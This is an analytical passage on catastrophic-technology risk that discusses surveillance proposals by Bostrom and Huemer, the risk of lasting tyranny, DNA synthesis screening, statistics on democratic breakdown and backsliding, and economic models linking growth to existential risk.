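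This leaves policing and global governance. Policing would deal with individuals, while a global authority would stop states from using devastating weapons and make every state police its own people. Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could serve as this authority. He argues that if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one country to go without adequate controls. He compares a country that refused them because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Russell had wanted a world government to control the weapons of states, but Bostrom's global authority would also have to ensure surveillance inside private homes.

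### The arithmetic of rare attackers

The danger depends heavily on how many people are able to attack. Suppose that each capable person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in any year, independently of the others, and that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then

1 − (1 − p × (1 − s))ⁿ

where n is the number of capable people, p is each person's yearly chance of trying, and s is the share of attempts that the police stop.

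| Capable people | Attempts stopped | Successful attacks expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.001 | About 0.1% |

With a million capable people, police who stopped 99 per cent of attempts would miss one every ten years on average. The chance of at least one success in a decade would be about 63 per cent. No police force is known to stop 99 per cent of any common crime. The last row shows that keeping the number of capable people at 10,000 instead of a million would lower the risk as much as a hundredfold cut in the share of attempts that police miss.

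The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented. The true rate may be lower among people with the skills to do great harm, since most of them have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice odd behavior. It may be higher after a first attack, because attackers copy one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide.

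### A camera around every neck

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is a thought experiment about what very effective policing might look like. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software watch the officers for abuse.

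He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person per year, monitoring all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons might exceed that. The estimate leaves out what people would lose by living under constant observation. A low price would also let any dictator afford the same system.

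False alarms would be a serious problem even if the officers were honest. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, police would face 800,000 innocent suspects. At the same error rate, watching only the million people capable of an attack would produce 100 false alarms a year. Frightened governments might also act on weak evidence. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, and expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

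He has substantial reservations of his own. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow an alternative. He says he has set aside most of these objections because they are well known, and he does not judge whether the remedies would be desirable overall.

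He does argue against waiting for a clear threat. A surveillance system would take years to build, while someone might publish a dangerous method tomorrow, leaving only days or hours to react. One compromise would be to build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it. This safeguard would depend on those bodies staying independent, and a ruler bent on tyranny would attack their independence first.

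### A case for tyranny from a defender of liberty

*The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, had long thought there was no very strong argument against libertarianism, the view that government should do very little, but he now thought he had found one.

He begins by estimating how many lives are at stake. If humanity lasts another million years, with a steady population of eight billion and lifespans of 80 years, 100 trillion people are still to come. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction therefore carries an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would dismiss so small a risk.

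Huemer also believes that freer societies have more crime, and that this was worth accepting while a criminal could kill only a few people, or at most thousands. But technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and people can use almost any useful technology to do harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything for little money. People are so varied that among eight billion somebody would do it, and he predicts that humanity would end the day after such a technology appeared.

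Huemer considers two milder solutions, targeted restrictions and defence, and doubts both. Targeted restrictions have worked for nuclear weapons, but governments may not foresee every future danger. Defences also depend on foreseeing the danger, and he thinks they usually cost more than attack. During the Cold War, for example, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The only solution Huemer has left is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials, and he asks his readers for a better idea.

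One reader answered that states have been the most effective at destroying whole peoples, so a stronger state adds to the risk. Huemer agreed, but replied that this objection doesn't address the danger from individuals. Another reader suggested making manufacturers liable for how customers use their products, which would give sellers a reason to check every buyer. Liability could help when a seller has money to lose and can trace its product, but no court could collect damages if the product destroyed the world.

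The prediction of extinction within a day is the weakest step because it assumes that a technology goes straight from discovery to universal use. New technologies usually begin as expensive equipment in a few expert hands, and Bostrom allows that this stage might last several years, during which governments could vet the experts and prepare defences. The missile example is also inconclusive, because a missile shield has to hit each missile, whereas clean indoor air protects against many germs at once, including some not yet identified.

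### The danger of a permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the totalitarianism that such measures might lead to. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, he asked why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Some lost wars, and others softened when a leader died and less committed successors took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. People could also see from free countries abroad that they could live better.

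Caplan feared that technology could remove these limits. Better surveillance could expose disloyal officials before they rose to the top, longer lives could postpone the succession, and a world government would leave no free country for comparison. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

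By Caplan's estimates, which are personal guesses, merging all countries into one would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny. If such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world state is worth having only if it cuts the risk of extinction from other sources by at least 25 points. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a world state should therefore accept one, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten should not. Most disasters that meet the definition of devastation would leave billions of people alive, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true and still not justify the risk.

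*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in an essay contest for criticism of effective altruism, argues that a world state might abuse its monopoly. To prevent dangerous inventions for centuries, the state would have to stay in power, which would give it reason to crush dissenters, blame unpopular minorities for its failures, and hold back harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals. As examples of mass killing by governments, the essay cites the Khmer Rouge, which killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people, and the Mongol conquests, which may have killed over a tenth of the world's.

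The state would also need dangerous technology for itself, including AI to analyse the recordings and perhaps nuclear weapons to deter revolt. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* therefore argues that it would search for technologies capable of destroying civilisation. The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Chinese police's use of facial recognition give little reason to think that a government with a monopoly on such technology would use it only to stop mass murderers.

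A further objection is that governments with the power to solve a problem may lack the will. They already have full authority over their own roads and farms, yet many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful uses of water because organised groups benefit. A world state would have the same kinds of politics, with voters even further from the decisions. This is a strong objection to assuming that global governance would simply prohibit the destructive use of weapons. It is weaker against more limited arrangements, and the essay accepts that some international policing of nuclear and other weapons could help.

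### Putting defence first

Critics of universal surveillance still need another way to stop attackers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* relies mainly on fast and varied progress. Suppose there is one deadly technology and one antidote to discover. If people discover them one at a time in random order, the deadly one comes first half the time, but if they discover both together, nobody faces the danger unprotected. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for an antidote. The argument works only if every danger has an antidote that people can deploy in time. A vaccine must reach billions of people, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once, and faster progress also brings the attack forward.

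The alternative is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He favoured technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as air filtration, vaccines, secure software and encryption. He cited Switzerland as a historical parallel, because its mountains made it easier to defend and so helped it remain free.

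Buterin did not think that defence would always arrive in time. In January 2025 he discussed legal liability for AI and an emergency power to cut the world's large-scale computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Although he distrusts central control, he had thus accepted a global restriction on machines, though not on people.

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), published by AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that free societies should invest in early warning and spare capacity because they adapt faster than governments that try to eliminate every risk. It cites terrorist attacks in Boston and Paris that mass surveillance did not prevent, and the COVID-19 vaccines that private companies developed. But the attacks that happened are weak evidence of how many others surveillance stopped. The vaccines depended heavily on public research and government orders,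 and the first large Western country to approve one did so almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic code. About 1.5 million people had died by then, according to official counts. The same delay would have been far worse with a deadlier virus.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes the danger as seriously as Huemer does. He thinks that science will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that let a small group do catastrophic damage, and that some of them might defeat every defence. Very advanced AI, he thinks, would hasten their discovery. He doesn't treat ruin as inevitable, because violence between people has declined over several centuries even as individuals gained much more power. He proposes "coceleration", in which safety advances along with capability.

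Markets provide some of that safety on their own. Nielsen recalls the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, whose sales never recovered from a series of crashes, while rival makers learned to build safer aircraft. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly, but people can't avoid an airborne virus as easily. Companies therefore gain little from preventing pandemics, and American voters have given presidents little credit for preparing for disasters. Defence against cheap weapons will therefore need public money even where markets are healthy.

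### Warrants, licences and DNA orders

Targeted legal controls reduce the number of people capable of an attack and add barriers for those who remain. Three barriers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts would together stop 99.9 per cent, if getting past one barrier does not improve an attacker's chance at the next. In the example of a million capable people, this would reduce the yearly risk to about 1 per cent without placing anyone under video surveillance.

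A warrant is enough when attackers leave evidence and the police act on it. Aum's members left evidence, but the Japanese police failed to act. Warrants are much less useful against one careful person whom nobody suspects. Licensing laboratories and vetting their staff helps against outsiders, but the staff can be dangerous too. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist who had helped with the investigation and who killed himself before any trial. Nielsen points out that Ivins's defence work had given him both the knowledge and the material.

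DNA synthesis is the most promising place for a further barrier. Researchers can order DNA online from companies that make it. According to Nielsen, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do about 80 per cent of this work. They have agreed to check their customers and to compare each order with a list of regulated pathogens. If someone orders a dangerous sequence without permission, these companies refuse the order and tell the police.

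An attacker can choose a company that does not screen, so the 80 per cent figure is not the share of attackers that screening stops. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs failed to recognise them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Laboratories could also bypass the companies by making their own DNA on small machines, so Bostrom would rather leave synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

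Screening also threatens privacy on a small scale, because consortium members keep records of customers' orders for at least eight years. Nielsen describes a prototype called SecureDNA that checks orders in encrypted form, so the screening service never learns what a customer is making. Companies could also store encrypted records that only an outside authority could unlock, for instance after a suspicious outbreak, with the key acting as a search warrant. Nielsen hopes to extend this approach to surveillance that would prevent catastrophe while protecting liberty, with separate institutions checking one another, but he calls it "an idea of last resort" and has no complete design.

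Governments have been slow to require any of this. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, starting in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance for companies in 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider law on biotechnology, and early in 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill that would require American companies to screen. At the start of 2026, a private buyer in the United States could still legally order from a company that did not screen.

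This delay is a poor argument for watching everyone, since governments have not yet tried the less drastic measure that most experts recommend. Targeted controls can work as long as an attack requires something scarce, such as a specialised supplier, a licensed laboratory or years of training. Training may become less scarce first. Nielsen cites an experiment in which volunteers asked two versions of a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version usually refused, but a version altered to remove its restrictions gave some of them nearly all the key information. They could have found it elsewhere with more effort, and nobody tested whether they could have done the laboratory work. If AI, cheap equipment and common materials someday made an attack possible without anything scarce, as in the story of the glass, the metal and the battery, licences and screening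 would have nothing left to control.

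## How easily liberal democracies break down, 2006–2026

Warrants, licences and inspections protect people only while courts and legislatures stay independent, and societies will have to manage dangerous technology for longer than most constitutions have lasted. If every democracy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, about 37 in 100 will survive a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, about 90 will. Even the lower rate may be too high if ten democracies hold the same dangerous weapon, because the chance that all ten last the century is only about 37 per cent if their breakdowns are independent.

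### Income and survival

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, estimated how often democracies had failed. They classified the governments of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, and asked why rich countries are mostly democratic. The data favoured the theory that democracies begin for many reasons, including lost wars and the deaths of dictators, but survive more often in rich countries. The data gave less support to the rival theory that dictatorships turn into democracies as they get richer.

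Incomes in the table are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices. On this scale Indonesia had about $2,000 per head in 1990 and Spain about $9,600. The last column shows what would happen if the yearly rate continued for 20 years.

| Income per head | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly rate | Democracies left out of 100 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 7 |
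| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 31 |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% | 48 |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% | 79 |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per head in 1975, the year before a military coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income, and none broke down.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that dictatorship becomes less attractive as a country gets richer. The losers of an election can accept a share of the national income or fight for all of it. In a rich country, the extra income is worth less to them because they already have plenty, and what a fight destroys takes longer to rebuild. Education also helped democracies survive, but income had a much stronger effect.

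The 736 years of data on rich democracies include no breakdowns, but that is not enough to establish that democracy in rich countries is "impregnable". If the true rate of breakdown were 0.4 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time, and a democracy would have a one in three chance of failing within a century. The data also come from a single period, when most rich democracies were growing quickly and many had American military protection.

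Other research suggests that income matters less. *Level of Development and Democracy* found that income had only a modest effect on democracy in Latin America between 1945 and 1996, where some poor democracies survived and some fairly rich ones did not. When economists later compared each country with its own past, the link between income and democracy disappeared. Something in a country's earlier history may have made it both rich and democratic.

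Recent events cast more doubt on the threshold. Adjusted for American inflation, $6,055 in 1985 is about $18,000 today. Hungary and Turkey both have more than twice that income per head, and the V-Dem project, which measures democracy around the world, now classifies both as autocracies. In each country an elected leader did most of the damage, over many years and without cancelling elections. Przeworski and Limongi classified governments only as democracies or dictatorships, so their method was better suited to detecting coups than gradual decline.

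### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, explains why neither wealth nor a good constitution is enough to preserve liberty. They plot the power of the state against the power of society. Society is powerful when citizens can organise, protest and hold officials to account. If the state is much stronger than society, the result is despotism, as in China. If the state is too weak, people have no protection from warlords, feuds or oppressive customs. Liberty lasts only in a corridor between these regions, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

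When the state gains a new power, such as an income tax or a national police force, citizens need a new means of controlling it, such as a free press or strong trade unions, to keep the country in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The corridor widens as the state and society both grow stronger, so a country where both are strong can stay in it despite a larger imbalance than a country where both are weak.

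If they are right, the universal surveillance Bostrom describes would be most dangerous when a government introduced it quickly, before citizens had new ways to watch officials. A state too weak to inspect its own laboratories would be outside the corridor on the other side. Society's strength also depends partly on rulers needing workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and machines could reduce that need.

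The book contains no measurements, and both kinds of power are hard to measure. Without measurements, anyone can explain a lost democracy afterwards by saying that it had left the corridor. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) tried to fill this gap by having four language models score 12 countries from 0 to 10 on each kind of power in each decade, at a total cost of about $15. For each decade, a model first listed the main events and trends, then gave its scores with those for earlier decades in view.

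The averaged scores put Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor, and China and Iran above it. Chile left the corridor after the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Songhori had expected Zambia to be a state that existed mostly on paper, but the models put it inside the corridor because of its peaceful transfers of power.

These results are weak evidence for the theory. The models' training data almost certainly included V-Dem's ratings, and it also covered the book. One model's answer about Britain in the 1830s mentioned how Acemoglu and Robinson treat that period. When Songhori compared one model's scores with V-Dem's, changes in society's power matched moderately well in some countries, but changes in state power hardly matched in most. The V-Dem measure used for state power was control of territory, which barely varies in established states. Songhori also drew the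 corridor's edges by eye, so the scores cannot show how much imbalance a democracy can survive.

### Twenty years of falling scores

Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a total of up to 100. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that scores fell in 54 countries in 2025 and rose in 35. It was the twentieth year in a row in which scores fell in more countries than they rose.

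More reassuringly, the same report shows that 76 of the 87 countries Freedom House rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free ever since. Losing 11 in 20 years is a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, which would leave roughly half of the 87 still Free after a century. Losing the rating can be much milder than a breakdown. Hungary lost it in 2018 while still holding contested elections, but Mali lost it through a coup. Countries in the middle category, Partly Free, did worse. Since 2005, nine have risen to Free and 19 have fallen to Not Free.

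Counting people instead of countries changes the result again. The organisation's press release, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, says 21 per cent of the world's people live in Free countries, down from 46 per cent. Most of that fall comes from India's downgrade to Partly Free in 2020.

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts detailed questions about individual countries. A statistical model adjusts for some experts rating more harshly than others. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the government.

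In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though doubts about borderline cases mean the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. They find 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. The size of the global decline depends on how they average the countries.

| How countries count in the average | Peak | Fall since the peak | The 2025 level compared with the past |
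|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The average in the last row probably matters most for dangerous technology, because large economies develop most of it. But China's growth lowers that average even in years when no country becomes less free.

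According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the present wave of democratic decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

Both indices rely on judgement. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, instead used facts that any informed observer would agree on, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Ruling parties had lost office at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, shrunk. Leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were being killed.

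Little and Meng give two possible explanations. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that these facts do not capture, or constant news about democratic decline may have made experts judge more harshly. They think the second explains at least part of the gap, but they do not deny that democracy has declined in places such as Hungary and Venezuela. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, a commentary on their article, agrees that earlier claims of a global decline were overstated.

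Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about the global trend in democracy makes experts gloomier about their own country. They surveyed 334 people who rate countries for V-Dem, 88 per cent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. They asked a random half about the world before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this half rated the trend in their own country at 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

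The experts also rated changes in local restaurants, and the question about global democracy did make them gloomier about those, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts are less easily swayed on the subject they know best. That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test, because changing the order of two questions can add little to the effect of years of bad news. Several of the researchers also help to run V-Dem.

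The two sets of findings may be compatible. Nord and colleagues find that over the past ten years freedom of expression has worsened in 44 countries, but the quality of elections in only 22. Ruling parties can still lose elections while the press and the courts get weaker. This is fairly good news for Popper's argument, which depends on voters being able to remove bad rulers, but worse news for safety, because hidden dangers often come to light through journalists, courts and independent inspectors. Little and Meng's election data also stop in 2020, before the recent changes in the United States.

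### How elected leaders weaken courts and oversight

El Salvador shows how quickly a popular president can remove legal limits on his power. Nayib Bukele took office in 2019, and the Supreme Court often ruled against him. After winning a large majority in the legislature in 2021, his party replaced the attorney general and all the judges of the court's constitutional chamber. The new judges soon set aside the constitution's ban on re-election. Bukele won again in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

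El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, won more than 80 per cent of the vote in 2024, after the police had jailed tens of thousands of suspected gang members, many on little evidence, and the murder rate had fallen steeply. This supports Bostrom's expectation that frightened people would accept harsh policing. It also shows that a safety measure can help a ruler escape the courts that are supposed to supervise its use.

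Hungary's Viktor Orbán relied more on electoral law. His party, Fidesz, won enough seats in 2010 to change the constitution by itself, and redrew the constituencies in its favour before the 2014 election. Freedom House lowered Hungary's score from 93 in 2005 to 65 in 2025. In Mexico, the governing party and its allies in Congress voted in 2024 to abolish the independent institute that helped citizens and journalists obtain government documents. They also made judges stand for election, which gives the judges a reason not to anger the party in power.

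The two indices differ on how far the United States has declined. Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points to 81 in 2025, citing a paralysed Congress, pressure on free speech and weaker safeguards against corruption, but still rates it Free. Nord and colleagues no longer count the country as a liberal democracy, and describe the fastest concentration of power in a presidency in modern history. Their measure of how far Congress restrains the president fell by a third in one year. They put American democracy overall back at its 1965 level, although they stress that the situation then was very different. They find elections largely unaffected so far.

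### Recoveries

Several countries have stopped or reversed such a decline. Poland's Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023, filled the constitutional court with allies and gave parliament control of the council that nominates judges. Unlike Fidesz, it never had enough seats to rewrite the constitution. In the October 2023 election, turnout was about 74 per cent, and an opposition coalition led by Donald Tusk won a majority.

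Repair in Poland has been slow. The president, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked much of the new government's programme, and in 2025 voters elected a successor backed by the same party. More than 2,000 judges owe their posts to the altered judicial council, and dismissing them all would look like an attack on the courts. The V-Dem Institute still lists Poland among the countries becoming more democratic, along with Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency in 2022 and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of plotting a coup.

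South Korea recovered much faster. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, legislators climbed fences to get into parliament and voted the declaration down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Recoveries change the arithmetic, because the survival figures for a century treat every breakdown as permanent. If *b* is the yearly chance that a democracy breaks down and *r* is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy, the share of countries that are democracies eventually settles at

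r ÷ (r + b)

In Przeworski and Limongi's data for countries with incomes above $5,000, *r* was 5.7 per cent and *b* was 0.23 per cent, which gives a long-run share of 96 per cent. If *b* rose to 1 per cent, the share would still be 85 per cent.

The result is much more sensitive to a change that keeps dictators in power. If *b* stays at 0.23 per cent but better surveillance cuts *r* to 0.1 per cent, the share of democracies falls to about 30 per cent. If dictatorships never fell, the share would eventually reach zero, however rarely democracies broke down. Totalitarianism could therefore become permanent, as Caplan fears, even if democracies become no more fragile than they are now.

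### Stagnation and tolerance

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that stagnation damages democracy even in rich countries. People judge their standard of living partly against their own past and partly against other people. While incomes are rising, most people can feel better off than they were, so they worry less about how they compare with others. When incomes stop rising, they can get ahead only by doing better than others, and they become less willing to accept immigrants, help the poor or extend rights to minorities.

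Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. Southern states took the vote from Black citizens in the 1890s, after years of hardship for farmers, whereas Congress passed the great civil rights laws of the 1960s during a long boom. The Nazis came to power in Germany during a depression, and West Germany became a stable democracy during the rapid growth of the 1950s. The main exception, which Friedman acknowledges, is the American response to the Great Depression, when the country elected Franklin Roosevelt and expanded support for the poor.

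Przeworski and Limongi's figures support part of the argument. Democracies broke down at a rate of 5.2 per cent a year after incomes fell or stood still, and 1.6 per cent after incomes grew. The effect was strong in poor countries, where 12 of 107 such years of falling or flat incomes were followed by a breakdown. But among democracies with incomes above $6,000, their tables show that only one of 136 such years was followed by a breakdown, in Argentina. They also found that the previous year's growth mattered but growth over a longer period had no effect. That looks more like the effect of a sudden crisis than of the slow resentment Friedman describes.

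Recent history contains counterexamples in both directions. Japan is still a liberal democracy after decades of slow growth. Poland's economy grew every year from 1992 to 2019, yet its voters elected Law and Justice in 2015. India has had some of the fastest growth of any large country since 2005, while its Freedom House score has fallen from 76 to 62. Friedman could reply that average growth may hide stagnation for most families. That is a fair point about the United States, but in Poland ordinary people's incomes rose considerably. Stagnation may well make people less tolerant, but growth has not been enough to protect courts from an elected government that wants to control them.

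### Alliances and treaties

The liberal international order is the set of alliances, treaties and organisations that the United States and other democracies have maintained since 1945. It can decay even if its members stay democratic, and it can also survive without all of them being democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949, and Hungary remained in NATO and the European Union as its democracy declined.

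Healthy democracies sometimes abandon agreements. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all working democracies, decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and judged that the ban had become too dangerous to keep.

Democratic decline in the United States does more damage than decline elsewhere, because other democracies depend on its money and protection. Freedom House reports that in 2025 the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes, began to withdraw from international organisations and stopped condemning fraudulent elections abroad. European governments have also cut their spending on support for democracy, while authoritarian governments increasingly work together against election monitors and civil society groups. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American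 and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired without an agreed replacement.

International institutions can also help repair a member's democracy. The European Union withheld money from Poland over the changes to its courts, then gave it access to up to €137 billion in 2024 after the new government promised to restore the courts' independence. EU membership therefore gave Polish politicians a financial reason to repair the courts.

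By March 2025, Donald Tusk's government in Poland had begun to doubt the American protection that helps allies do without nuclear weapons. That month, while still trying to undo Law and Justice's changes to the courts, Tusk told parliament that Poland should explore options involving nuclear weapons.

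## Whether slow growth lowers or prolongs the danger, 2018–2025

Stagnation may make voters less tolerant and rulers more willing to use force, but it could still make the world safer if most of the danger comes from new technology. Some economists have tested this idea by adding a chance of extinction to the usual models of economic growth, and several of their models suggest that stagnation can be more dangerous than growth.

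Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for pursuing growth and safety together in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks governments should aim for the fastest growth they can sustain, as long as they respect a few nearly absolute human rights. His measure of growth includes leisure, unpaid work at home and a clean environment as well as ordinary output. His case depends on compounding. Cowen writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans.

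Growth can compound only while civilisation lasts, so Cowen treats the stability of civilisation, along with growth, as a leading aim of politics. He also thinks the welfare of people in the distant future matters as much as ours, which makes survival much more important than speed whenever the two conflict. Suppose civilisation could last another 10,000 years. Delaying all progress by ten years would lose about 0.1 per cent of that future, while lowering the chance of survival by one percentage point would lose 1 per cent of it. Someone with Cowen's values would therefore judge growth mainly by its effect on the chance of survival.

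### Time spent in danger

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually raises that chance. They begin with a model that has no government in it. The hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, and technology keeps advancing. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative hazard, X, and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is

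survival = e^(−X)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is possible only if X is finite, which means that the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero, and fall fast enough.

Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, before it is safe.

| Path | Years in danger | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
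| Twice the pace | 50 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Stagnation | 1,000 so far | 2 | 14%, and still falling |

Stagnation is the worst path because the world never leaves the dangerous stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one repetition would end in disaster.

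Faster progress can lower the total risk and still look like a mistake for decades. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year for 50 years, then 0.3 per cent for another 50, then zero. At twice the pace, each stage lasts 25 years. After 50 years, 90 per cent of fast worlds have survived, compared with 95 per cent of slow ones. But the fast worlds are then safe, while the slow ones still have the more dangerous stage ahead, and only 82 per cent of all slow worlds survive both stages.

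People who care mainly about the next 50 years would reasonably choose slow growth, as would politicians who want their votes. Aschenbrenner accepted this in an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, writing that critics of growth might seem right for a few hundred years. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of his 2019 draft, a reader who was unsure of having understood the paper said that the faster path in one graph seemed to have a higher risk of extinction over the next century. The reader asked why the paper's graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI mostly concern the next 20 to 100.

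If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain however fast growth is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that acceleration can't reduce a chance of survival that is already zero, but they note that it can bring catastrophe sooner. A society that stopped advancing at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would last 1,000 years on average, while one that advanced quickly to a permanent rate of 1 per cent would last about 100.

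### Safety as a luxury

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. In a second model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let an imaginary planner decide each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning risky processes or paying for systems that detect new diseases. Let A be the most that people could consume with existing technology, and x the share that they do consume. With the values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the formula is

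hazard rate = constant × A × x²

If technology doubles and people consume everything it provides, the hazard rate doubles too. If they keep their old consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, the hazard rate halves. They can also raise consumption by about 41 per cent and leave the hazard rate unchanged.

The planner's choices depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma. The simulation sets gamma at 1.5, a common estimate, which implies that giving up 1 per cent of income hurts about 29 per cent less after income has doubled. Richer people also have better lives to lose. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety while the world is poor, and after a certain point spends a rising share. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after a theory that inequality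 does the same as countries develop.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the turning point a "pivot to safety". In the magazine essay, Aschenbrenner's evidence is that rich countries gave up much more to slow Covid-19 than Americans did to slow the arguably deadlier influenza pandemic of 1918. The comparison is suggestive, but governments in 2020 also knew more about viruses, and many people could work from home.

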